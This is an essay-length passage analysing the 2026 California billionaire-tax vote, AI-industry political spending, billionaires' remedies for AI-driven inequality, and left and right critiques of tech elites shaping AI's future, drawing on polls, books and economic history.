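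The 21% figure is also based on the assumption that the state would have used Alphabet's market value. The measure's formula for untraded businesses was book value plus 7.5 times average yearly profit, while Alphabet's shares trade at a much higher multiple of profit.

Proposition 40 would have cost Brin a lot of money but hardly reduced his control over Google's AI. A 5% tax would have equaled the value of about 36 million of his roughly 719 million Alphabet shares, and a 21% tax about 150 million. He could have covered either amount, plus income tax on the sale, by selling only Class C shares, which carry no votes and make up about half of his holding.

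Zuckerberg made a deal with Meta to help him pay the tax without losing his stake, and some shareholders sued to block the deal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it*.

Founders of private start-ups had a stronger objection, since some are worth billions on paper but have little cash. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Mark Cuban wrote that if the tax passed, "only idiot startup founders stay in Cali". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, replied that most billionaires were not in that position, and suggested that those who were could give the state shares in exchange for a loan to pay the tax. The measure itself let owners defer the tax on some assets.

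### A rival measure on the same ballot

Opponents of the tax also put two measures of their own on the ballot through Building a Better California, a committee Brin set up in January 2026. Proposition 41 failed, but Proposition 42 passed. It amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on owning personal property, as well as most retroactive taxes. Personal property means everything except real estate, including shares, business interests, patents and retirement accounts.

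California can still tax income, including profit from selling shares. Some critics fear that courts could read the ban as covering capital gains too, according to Wallace (2026) in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's non-partisan fiscal adviser, expected the measure to make raising taxes somewhat harder but could not say how much revenue the state would lose (*Proposition 42*).

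Another clause would void any conflicting measure on the same ballot if Proposition 42 received more yes votes, according to the California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary*. The billionaires could therefore have blocked the tax even if voters approved it.

Early reports disagreed about whether Proposition 42 had passed, because its lead kept shrinking. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, reported 54% support on 5 November, with nearly 60% of the votes counted. The Associated Press did not call the result until 13 November. By then, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026), about 96% of the votes had been counted and the measure led by 2.6 points, which implies a split of about 51.3% to 48.7%. The state is due to certify the results of both measures on 11 December, so the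 figures may still change slightly.

Proposition 42 restricts legislators more than it restricts the union. The legislature can no longer pass a wealth tax as an ordinary law, even one drafted more carefully than Proposition 40. But Proposition 40 was a constitutional amendment, and a later amendment can undo an earlier one. The union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature finds no other way to fund healthcare. It would then have to persuade voters to give up a protection for their savings that they had recently approved.

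### Who paid, and for what

Several totals are in circulation, and they overlap.

| Sum | Who gave it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| $378.4 million | Wealthy opponents of the tax | Defeating Proposition 40 and passing 41 and 42 |
| More than $333 million | Donors to Building a Better California | The same three measures |
| $159 million | Billionaires | Passing Proposition 42 |
| About $102 million | Brin | His gifts to Building a Better California |
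| $33.5 million | Supporters of the tax | Passing Proposition 40 |

The largest figure, $378 million, covers the two countermeasures as well as the campaign against the tax, as *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) makes clear. But it is often presented as the cost of defeating the tax, as in the headline *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). If the figure includes the whole $159 million for Proposition 42, about $219 million was left for everything else, which is still more than six times what the supporters raised.

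Thiel's known contribution was much smaller. In December 2025 he gave $3 million to a political committee of the California Business Roundtable, a business lobby that opposed the tax. He did not earmark the gift for this campaign, so it may not be included in the $378.4 million. The venture capitalist John Doerr and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, also helped fund the opposition.

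The donors spent little compared with what the tax could cost them. Brin's $102 million equals a 5% tax on about $2 billion, and Fortune (2026) ranked him as the fourth-richest person in the world. The whole opposition campaign cost less than 1% of the lowest published estimate of the tax's revenue.

Self-interest may not be the full explanation. Brin now lists an address in Nevada and began cutting his ties with California before the residency date, so he may not have owed the tax. He may, however, have doubted that the state would accept his move. He has also compared the tax to the Soviet socialism his family fled when he was a child, and the comparison may be sincere.

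Not every billionaire agreed with him. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax, according to California Insider's *Tech CEOs, Founders React to Proposed California Billionaire Tax*, and the former hedge-fund manager Tom Steyer endorsed it.

### Would the tax have driven the money away?

Opponents mainly argued that billionaires would leave California and the state would lose their future taxes. Governor Gavin Newsom and Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate to succeed him, both made this argument. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association wanted more spending on healthcare, but they joined the coalition against the tax, partly because they worried about how the state would divide the money. The state Democratic Party endorsed the tax, and Senator Bernie Sanders campaigned for it.

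Billionaires leaving the state would have mattered less than opponents suggested. The tax's drafters estimated that California billionaires paid about $3 billion a year in state income tax, or 1% of the state's revenue, while economists at the conservative Hoover Institution estimated $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion. The drafters expected the wealth tax to raise about $100 billion over five years. The Hoover economists expected about $40 billion because they thought more people would escape it.

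Even on the Hoover figures, if every billionaire had left for good, it would have taken about seven years for the state to lose more than it gained from the tax. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected a yearly loss of under $1 billion, and at that rate it would take at least forty years.

These sums leave out a serious cost. Someone about to found a company might choose Texas for fear that the one-time tax would be repeated. Nobody can measure that loss, and California's wealth depends heavily on new companies. Newsom also objected, correctly, that a single payment would not fix a permanent budget gap, since the federal cuts continue after the money runs out.

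### How much did the spending matter?

Supporters of the tax said after the vote that the billionaires had bought the election. Their statement began, "Buying an election is not the same as winning the debate" (ABC News, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*, 2026). The polls partly support their claim.

The tax never had a secure majority. In January, a poll funded by its opponents found 48% of likely voters in favour (Graham, *Poll Funded by Opponents of California’s Wealth Tax*, 2026). In March, the Institute of Governmental Studies at Berkeley found 52% support (KQED, *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax*), but the margin of error was 2.5 points, so the true figure could have been slightly under half (Los Angeles Times, *California’s Proposed Billionaire Tax Gains Majority Support in New Poll*, 2026). By August, support in the institute's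 polling had fallen to 48%, with 41% against (NBC Palm Springs, *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds*, 2026).

In November, 47.2% voted yes. Support had hardly moved since August, but opposition had risen by about 12 points, roughly the share of people who had been undecided, so nearly all of them seem to have voted no. Some would have done so without any advertising, because people unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote to keep things as they are. But a great deal of advertising reached them in those months. Building a Better California had reserved $87 million worth by the summer.

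The tax would have passed if about three in every hundred voters had switched from no to yes, and an opposition campaign can have an effect of that size. In *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2015), Rogers and Middleton studied a group that mailed voting advice to randomly chosen precincts in Oregon in 2008. They concluded that two measures would have passed if the group had not campaigned against them.

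Researchers disagree about whether campaign spending does more to pass ballot measures or to defeat them. Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups were much better at blocking measures than at passing them. Stratmann's *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006) compared television advertising across California's media markets and found that supporters' advertisements worked at least as well as opponents'.

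Campaign money probably had its largest effect on Proposition 42. In August, 72% of voters had heard of the billionaire tax but fewer than a third knew of the countermeasures, so many people must have learned about Proposition 42 from its donor-funded campaign. The campaign advertised the measure as protection for voters' pensions and retirement accounts. Proposition 40 already exempted almost all of these except tax-free "Roth" accounts, where it counted only a billionaire's holdings above $10 million. The campaign could still claim to be warning about later taxes, because the constitution had not barred the legislature from taxing savings.

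The countermeasures may also have weakened the union before the main campaign began. Kiernan (2026) reports in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* that the countermeasures forced the union to spend most of its available money collecting signatures, which left little for answering the advertisements.

However, Proposition 41 lost despite backing from the same wealthy committee. Votes also varied by age and county in ways that advertising alone would not explain. According to the Associated Press's voter poll, most people under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 or over opposed it. San Francisco and Los Angeles counties voted for the tax, but Santa Clara County, at the center of Silicon Valley, voted against it.

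Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, attributes the result to Californians' long record of rejecting taxes. That explanation does not fit the rest of the ballot very well. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. They were willing to tax the rich, but a majority did not want the billionaire tax, or had come to believe that it would eventually apply to them.

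The margin was so small that the spending may well have decided the result. It could do so only because about half the voters already had doubts, which leading Democrats shared. Spending $378 million would probably not have defeated a tax that 65% of people firmly supported.

### AI money against AI money

In federal elections, the AI industry's money went to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, also supported it. The network wants a single set of light national rules for AI instead of different laws in each state, and it backs candidates of either party who agree.

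In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead the group. The gift was about a fifth of Leading the Future's starting funds, a far smaller imbalance than in California.

The two networks clashed over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target, and a super PAC linked to Public First Action paid for advertisements supporting him.

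Such groups care less about defeating one candidate than about warning the others. Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a group funded by cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of the industry, and he lost. The following year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Brown might have lost anyway, as Ohio was moving towards the Republicans. But even without proof that the money worked, a senator who had watched the race would have hesitated to anger the people who spent it.

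Rival donors weaken that kind of threat, because if one AI company attacks a candidate, another may help. But a candidate whose proposals all of these donors dislike may still get no help from them. OpenAI's co-founder and Anthropic, for example, disagree about how strictly to regulate AI companies, but neither is likely to fund a candidate who wants to break those companies up.

### What the billionaires would do instead

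Many technology billionaires accept that AI may make inequality much worse, and Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* collects their remedies. Most of these remedies would give people money or access to AI, but few would give them any say over it.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, would exempt the lower half of earners from federal income tax. The decision would be up to Congress, and the exemption would be easy to carry out. But the lower half already pays only about 3% of all federal income tax, and someone who has lost a job to AI has little income to tax.

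Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal HIGH INCOME", and argues that prices will not rise because robots will produce so much. The government would set the size of the payments and could cut them later. The robots' owners would keep their robots and presumably fund much of this through taxes, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for smaller payments and the means to do it.

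Sam Altman used to favour a basic income in cash but now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of AI's computing power. If AI becomes the main source of wealth, such a share might keep its value better than a fixed payment. But whoever ran the data centres would decide which models people could use and for what, whereas people with cash could choose another supplier.

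OpenAI went further in an April 2026 policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a four-day working week. Of these, only the fund could give the public some control as well as income, because it might vote the shares it owned. Its power would depend on which shares it held. Alphabet's Class C stock carries no votes, and a fund that bought every ordinary share SpaceX offered still could not remove Musk. If the fund did get real voting power, the politicians who appointed its managers would gain influence over the laboratories, and some people would find that more worrying than leaving control with the founders.

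Dario Amodei's proposal is the closest to Proposition 40. In his January 2026 essay, he gave other billionaires "a pragmatic argument" for supporting higher taxes on AI wealth, warning that if they did not help design a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Brin and his allies could say that Proposition 40 was the bad version, but Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on financial assets, however well designed, so California could not adopt a good version either without amending its constitution again.

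Newsom says he would support a national minimum tax on billionaires, which they could not avoid by moving to Nevada. Congress would have to pass it, and its members have seen how much the AI industry can spend on an election.

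## What critics say about futures designed by an elite

Critics on the left and the right object to a few rich people designing the future, for different reasons. Some think the rich are planning to abandon everybody else. Others think a dangerous ideology has taken over the AI laboratories, or that the laboratories are taking risks without anyone's permission. Economists worry more about monopoly and about who decides what AI is for. These arguments rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

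### Rushkoff and the escape plan

In 2017 the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff was offered about half his yearly salary as a professor to talk about the future of technology. He expected a hall full of bankers. By his account in *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2018), he instead sat at a table with five very rich men from the hedge-fund business, who had brought their own questions. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, and whether Google was really building Ray Kurzweil a home for his brain.

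One of the men Rushkoff describes, the head of a brokerage, had nearly finished an underground bunker and wanted to know how to keep authority over his guards after "the Event", the group's name for any disaster that brings society down. The men considered putting locks on the food supply that only they could open, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing the guards with robots. Rushkoff concluded that for these men the future of technology was about "just one thing: escape".

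Beyond the anecdote, Rushkoff argues that digital businesses harm people their owners never meet, such as children who pick through dumped electronics. The profits shield the owners from this harm, so they have less reason to reduce it, and as conditions get worse they want to withdraw further. He sees uploading one's mind to a computer as the most complete withdrawal. Andrew Orlowski had called the Singularity a lifeboat for the rich eight years earlier, and Rushkoff's essay ends with the same image.

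The meeting is weak evidence about the people who build AI, because the five men were financiers and Rushkoff did not name them. Two New Yorker articles contain better evidence. In 2017, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance". In 2016, Sam Altman said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land he could fly to.

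One reply to Rushkoff is that people who buy insurance don't usually want the disaster. A bunker costs a billionaire very little, and billionaires can own one while working hard to make sure nobody needs it. Rushkoff can answer that insurance sometimes makes people careless, but bunkers would have this effect only if their owners believed they would work. Nobody has shown that billionaires with bunkers take more risks than those without.

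Escape also describes technology billionaires' behaviour less well now than it did in 2018. In Krugman, *Gilded Rage*, the journalist Jacob Silverman describes two strategies among some of them. One was to leave mainstream politics, for example by building settlements at sea, and the other was to take over the government if they could not leave it. Sergey Brin did both on a smaller scale in 2026, when he moved to Nevada and spent $102 million on California's ballot measures. The spending shows that he still cares what happens in California, though he may care mostly about his own interests.

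### TESCREAL and its ancestry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google said she had resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). With the philosopher Émile Torres, a former advocate of longtermism, she coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for a news website, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

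The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism
- Extropianism, the libertarian branch of transhumanism that began in the 1980s
- Singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should try to make it go well
- Cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to minds spreading through the universe
- Rationalism, here meaning the online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
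- Effective altruism
- Longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do now

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. On DAIR's page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI research, and answer that the values behind the goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The paper traces people, donations and institutions from one movement to the next and into the AI laboratories. Gebru and Torres conclude that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the effort to build AGI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the laboratories avoid accountability.

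The critics' history of who knew and funded whom is largely sound, including Peter Thiel's donations to the Singularity Institute and his investment in DeepMind. Their inference about values is harder to defend. The essay *Against TESCREALISM* points out that having a eugenicist ancestor does not make someone a eugenicist, and that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who helped found modern statistics, all supported eugenics, but researchers still use methods they developed, such as correlation.

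An idea's origins can still help a critic decide what to examine. In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 model showed "sparks" of AGI. They took a definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics had signed in 1994, during the argument over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked race and IQ. The definition covers abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and doesn't mention race, so it is fairly ordinary despite its embarrassing source. Other cases might turn out worse, but critics need evidence for each one.

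The TESCREAL label also groups opponents together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether it is informative about the people it covers. Yudkowsky wants to ban the most advanced AI, while OpenAI's leaders want to build it. Thiel, who appears in many accounts of the bundle, accuses effective altruists of brainwashing AI researchers. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, uses the TESCREAL paper to argue for socialist organising. He adds to the bundle effective accelerationism, whose followers want AGI as fast as possible. He also describes effective altruists as wanting the United States to reach AGI before China, although many of them would rather slow everyone down.

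Gebru and Torres regard people who fear AGI and people who long for it as two sides of one movement, because both think that AGI will decide humanity's future and that a technological paradise is possible. This explains why the two camps use the same vocabulary and once attended the same conference, but it does not help a legislator choose between their proposals, which are opposites. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, notes that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

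In the paper's best argument, which is separate from its discussion of eugenics, Gebru and Torres say that nobody can test a system meant to do everything against a defined purpose, as engineers do with a bridge or a drug. They want researchers to build AI for specific tasks instead. Laboratories do test general models on thousands of particular tasks, which is better than nothing, but no list can cover all the uses that a billion people will find.

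### Becker on implausible futures

In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues that most of the futures technology billionaires promise cannot happen, or at least not for a very long time. He thinks people believe these promises because they reduce every problem to one that technology can solve, are good for business, and offer a way past every limit, including death.

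Becker's arguments from physics are strong. Elon Musk has promoted Mars as a refuge in case of disaster on Earth, but Becker points out that Earth was a better place to live than Mars even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, because it still had breathable air, water and a magnetic field. Jeff Bezos wants a trillion people to live in space so that civilisation's energy use can keep growing. Becker replies that exponential growth would soon exhaust the resources of space too. At 3% a year, today's energy use of about 20 trillion watts would equal the Sun's entire output in roughly 1,000 years and that of all the stars in the Milky Way about 800 years later, though even light takes some 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

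That calculation rules out endless growth at 3% but allows several centuries of it, which would still transform human life. Becker is also much less convincing about AI than about Mars. He doubted that language models were on the way to human-level intelligence and thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. Since his book appeared, AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. This makes it very hard to dismiss AI in general as hype, though it does not prove that an intelligence explosion will follow.

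Becker's moral objection does not depend on his forecasts. Someone who believes that trillions of future lives depend on his company may treat present harms as trivial. This belief would be convenient for a founder even if it were true. Many longtermists, however, conclude that the size of the future is a reason to be more careful.

### Who gave permission?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by Max Tegmark, organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, explained the second condition in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

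The argument has two premises. People should not expose others to a grave risk without their agreement, and building superhuman AI exposes everyone to such a risk. The leaders of the main laboratories have themselves said that AI might cause human extinction, so they can hardly deny the second premise. The first needs qualification, because every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them. People tolerate this because the risk from any one driver is small, most of them benefit from roads, and the law can punish reckless drivers. None of these conditions clearly holds for superhuman AI.

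Some people who take AI risk seriously also acknowledge this difficulty. In an online discussion of *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay criticising Gebru and Torres, one commenter conceded that it would be a problem if the best moral theories about future people justified "publicly unacceptable" levels of risk today.

#### What the surveys found

Most Americans want more outside control of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. About a week later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*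 (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control.

It is less clear who they think should be in charge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 adults for the RAND Corporation in March and April 2025 (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed another 2,000 that autumn for the Future of Life Institute (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an undated Fox News poll of voters asked about regulation and oversight.

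| Survey | Question | Most popular answer | Result for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | None of the above, followed by multinational and public-private partnerships | Less popular than either partnership |
| Bryson Gillette | Who should determine whether and how to develop it? | International scientific organisations | Fourth |
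| Navigator Research | Which three would you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts (48%) | 21% |
| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? | The tech industry (28%) | First |

The results depend heavily on the choices offered. The technology industry came first in the Fox News poll, but the other choices were state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). When a survey includes scientists or independent experts as a choice, many people pick them. So the Fox News result probably reflects distrust of politicians more than confidence in Google or OpenAI.

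Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some of the people who chose it may instead have rejected every option, which would be more worrying for anyone trying to design an institution that the public will accept. Among respondents who did choose an option, those who cared most about monitoring AI tended to prefer multinational partnerships, while those most worried about China tended to prefer the US government or private firms.

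The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its survey deserves extra scrutiny. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that only 5% wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible" and that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or only once proven safe. Bryson Gillette did put both sides to respondents. 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and nearly two-thirds said concentrating power in whoever created superhuman AI was a good reason not to.

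Respondents rated each form of regulation separately, and the three most popular included both rules like those for pharmaceuticals and rules like those for software. Governments regulate drugs very strictly and most software hardly at all. This suggests that many people want some regulation but have not decided how much.

The surveys also offer little evidence that the public wants to make these decisions itself. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. But Alex Bores, who had by then lost his race for Congress, launched the new organisation that commissioned the poll, and AI came last among the poll's 13 issues. Fathom's *AI Governance* found that people supported community input into AI decisions in principle but ranked it well below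 trust and accountability. The share of voters who put AI among their top five issues did rise, though, from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator Research.

Most people seem to want independent experts to supervise the companies. Experts are also an unelected elite, but they would have less money at stake, and a legislature could replace them.

#### Inventions and votes

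Defenders of the laboratories reply that nobody voted on electricity, aeroplanes or the internet either. If inventors had needed majority approval, many useful things would have arrived late or not at all. People give a kind of consent when they buy a product, and can go to court if it harms them.

*The red flag (not that one)* (John Q, 2026) tells the history of the car in Britain and supports this reply only in part. Its author is the economist John Quiggin, who also doubted Kurzweil's timetable. Britain relaxed its rules for motor vehicles in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars, and abolished its speed limit in 1931. In 1934, when barely one household in ten owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns the next year, and the police enforced it. Road deaths fell by more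 than a tenth in the first year and are now below 2,000 annually, despite far more traffic.

A democracy brought cars under control without having approved them in advance, but only after thousands of deaths. Most of the victims were pedestrians who had not accepted the risk by buying a car. People who refuse to use chatbots are in the same position, because avoiding the product does not protect them from its effects on their jobs or their country.

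The public has voted on a technology before, and consulting the public does not always lead to refusal. In 1978 Austrians decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a nuclear power station that the country had already built. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic-engineering research at Harvard while a panel made up mostly of non-scientists studied the risks. The panel let the work resume under extra safety rules, and Cambridge later became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

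Courts are slow to give redress. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not rule against the company until August 2024. Large AI models went from obscurity to mass use in that time. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The Rich Are Not Like You and Me* that social scientists used to expect rivals, the public and markets to restrain the stranger impulses of powerful people, but that none of these has proved reliable lately. AI laboratories do lose customers to better rivals, but customers seldom know enough about safety to punish a company for neglecting it.

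### Acemoglu and Johnson on the direction of technology

The MIT economists and 2024 Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not automatically make most people richer. Inventors and investors can develop it to help workers, or to replace or monitor them. Those who choose the direction, they write, usually choose one that suits themselves and persuade others that it is the only one available.

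The economic argument depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose 100 people in a call centre each handle 100 calls a day. If software takes over 8,000 of the 10,000 calls, the firm needs only 20 people. Output per employee rises from 100 calls to 500, but one more employee would still handle only 100, so the firm has no reason to compete for workers by raising pay. If the software instead helps each person handle 150 calls, another employee is worth more to the firm, which then has a reason to hire and to pay more.

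Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose firm backs the Leading the Future super PACs, overlooks this distinction in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that markets set wages according to workers' marginal productivity, so technology raises wages by raising productivity. His conclusion follows only for technology that raises marginal productivity, and even then workers may need other employers or a union to get the increase.

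Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical example is the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the following sixty years wages grew faster than output. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change partly to technologies such as railways, which created many new kinds of work, and partly to trade unions, a wider right to vote and laws on factory conditions.

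An optimist can accept all these figures and still argue that the machines were beneficial in the end, since they left every British worker better off by 1900. But sixty years was longer than most people's lives, and the people who were harmed did not live to see the benefits. It is harder to determine how much politics contributed to the later gains. Wages might have risen anyway once factories ran short of workers, and one country's history is not enough to separate the two causes.

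Acemoglu and Johnson also describe how past success can make one man's vision hard to resist. Ferdinand de Lesseps had built the Suez Canal against expert advice, so investors believed him when he promised another sea-level canal, across Panama. The plan did not suit the terrain, some 22,000 workers died, mostly of disease, and his company collapsed in 1889. American engineers were later able to finish a canal with locks, because a failed canal does not prevent anyone from building a better one.

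They propose steering research towards tools that help workers, through taxes, subsidies and a stronger voice for employees. The strongest objection is that governments may not be good at this. Nobody can easily predict whether a coding assistant will make junior programmers more valuable or unnecessary, and companies seeking the subsidy would describe any product as helpful to workers.

In an August 2025 survey reported in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, 57% of workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat, with little difference between people with and without degrees. But young people in focus groups worried that AI was shifting power from employees to employers. Paul Krugman, another Nobel laureate in economics, notes in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing* that workers' share of US national income is at an 80-year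 low. The share began falling long before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the main cause, though it might prolong the decline.

### Monopoly, politics and labour

Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The Market Power of Technology* (2023) that innovation naturally produces monopoly unless governments prevent it. A successful inventor gets a temporary advantage from patents or secrecy, then makes it last by using the profits to improve the product, buy rivals and attract customers who find it costly to leave. Kurz thinks this happened in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century and has been happening again since about 1980.

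He measures monopoly by how much the value of companies' shares exceeds the value of the capital they use. In a 2017 paper he estimated that this excess rose from almost nothing in the early 1980s to about four-fifths of the US stock market's value in 2015. Some of it must come from sources other than monopoly, such as software, skilled teams and investors' hopes for growth, so his figure is better evidence of a trend than of its exact size.

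Kurz wants to make it much harder for dominant firms to buy promising young ones. Such a rule might have stopped Google from acquiring DeepMind in 2014 and left one more independent laboratory. But DeepMind needed far more computing power than its investors were paying for, and without a rich buyer it might have achieved less. Its founders might also have had to accept a partnership much like OpenAI's with Microsoft.

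The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applies a similar argument to AI in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The report notes that several challengers looked ready to upset the market in 2023, but two years later the main players were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two depended on larger companies for money. The institute attributes this to the belief that bigger models are better, because only a few companies can afford the chips and data centres they need. It argues that people should focus less on whether ChatGPT is useful and more on whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society.

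The report is much weaker on business and technology. Its claim that no profitable uses of AI exist "or are even on the horizon" was already bold in 2025, and companies now pay large sums for AI that writes software. The institute's case about concentration does not depend on that claim, because if AI is useful and profitable, the few companies that can afford to build it will have more power.

The best evidence against the institute's view is that newcomers have done well. Anthropic now trains some of the best models in the world, and the best open-weight model comes from China. These are signs of real competition, although Anthropic still gets computing power from rivals such as Google and SpaceX. Competition between six companies may keep prices low for customers while leaving everybody else with no say in what the companies build.

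Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, compares the AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that they take other people's writing and art as raw material, use cheap labour in poor countries, and justify both with a promise to benefit humanity. Her best evidence is about labour. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI's systems could learn to filter it. OpenAI paid their employer $12.50 an hour for the work. Hao interviewed some of these workers, who described lasting psychological harm.

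The companies could answer that such wages were ordinary for Nairobi and that somebody had to teach the filter what to block, but this does not explain why a company with OpenAI's resources could not pay for proper psychological care. Hao's case was weaker on water. Because of a confusion over units, her book greatly overstated how much a planned Google data centre in Chile would use compared with local residents, which she corrected after the blogger Andy Masley pointed it out. The comparison with empires also has limits, since AI companies do not conquer territory and most of their users choose to use them.

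### Critics on the right

Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and class, made a conservative case against the technology industry in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020). In *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, 2026), he argues that elite technology companies are now more powerful than any state except China. He compares their owners to the barons who confronted King John in 1215, but considers a new Magna Carta unlikely. He expects the established companies to survive when the stock bubble bursts, and their owners to go on ruling.

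Kotkin supports this by saying Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. Such claims usually compare the value of a company's shares with a country's annual output, which makes companies look larger than they are. A government can also tax a company, break it up or imprison its managers, while a company can only lobby, sue or leave. Kotkin's argument is stronger when he writes about the industry's hold over information and young people's attention.

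He also objects to the view that the industry is a right-wing force. Employees of leading AI firms had given about $2 million to Democrats by the summer of 2026, nearly ten times what they gave to Republicans. Jim Wunderman, a former head of a Bay Area business group, told Kotkin that chief executives go along because they "fear their employees". This is a useful correction, but the employees' gifts are tiny compared with the $100 million that Leading the Future started with. The staff and the owners may support different politicians.

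Other conservatives object for different reasons. Riley (2026), in *What Would Jefferson and Madison Make of Musk and Altman?*, defends free markets against the technology leaders. He contrasts the old idea that society needs a philosopher-king with Adam Smith's view that people do better when many pursue their own interests without central direction. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence alongside five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Navigator Research found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation of AI.

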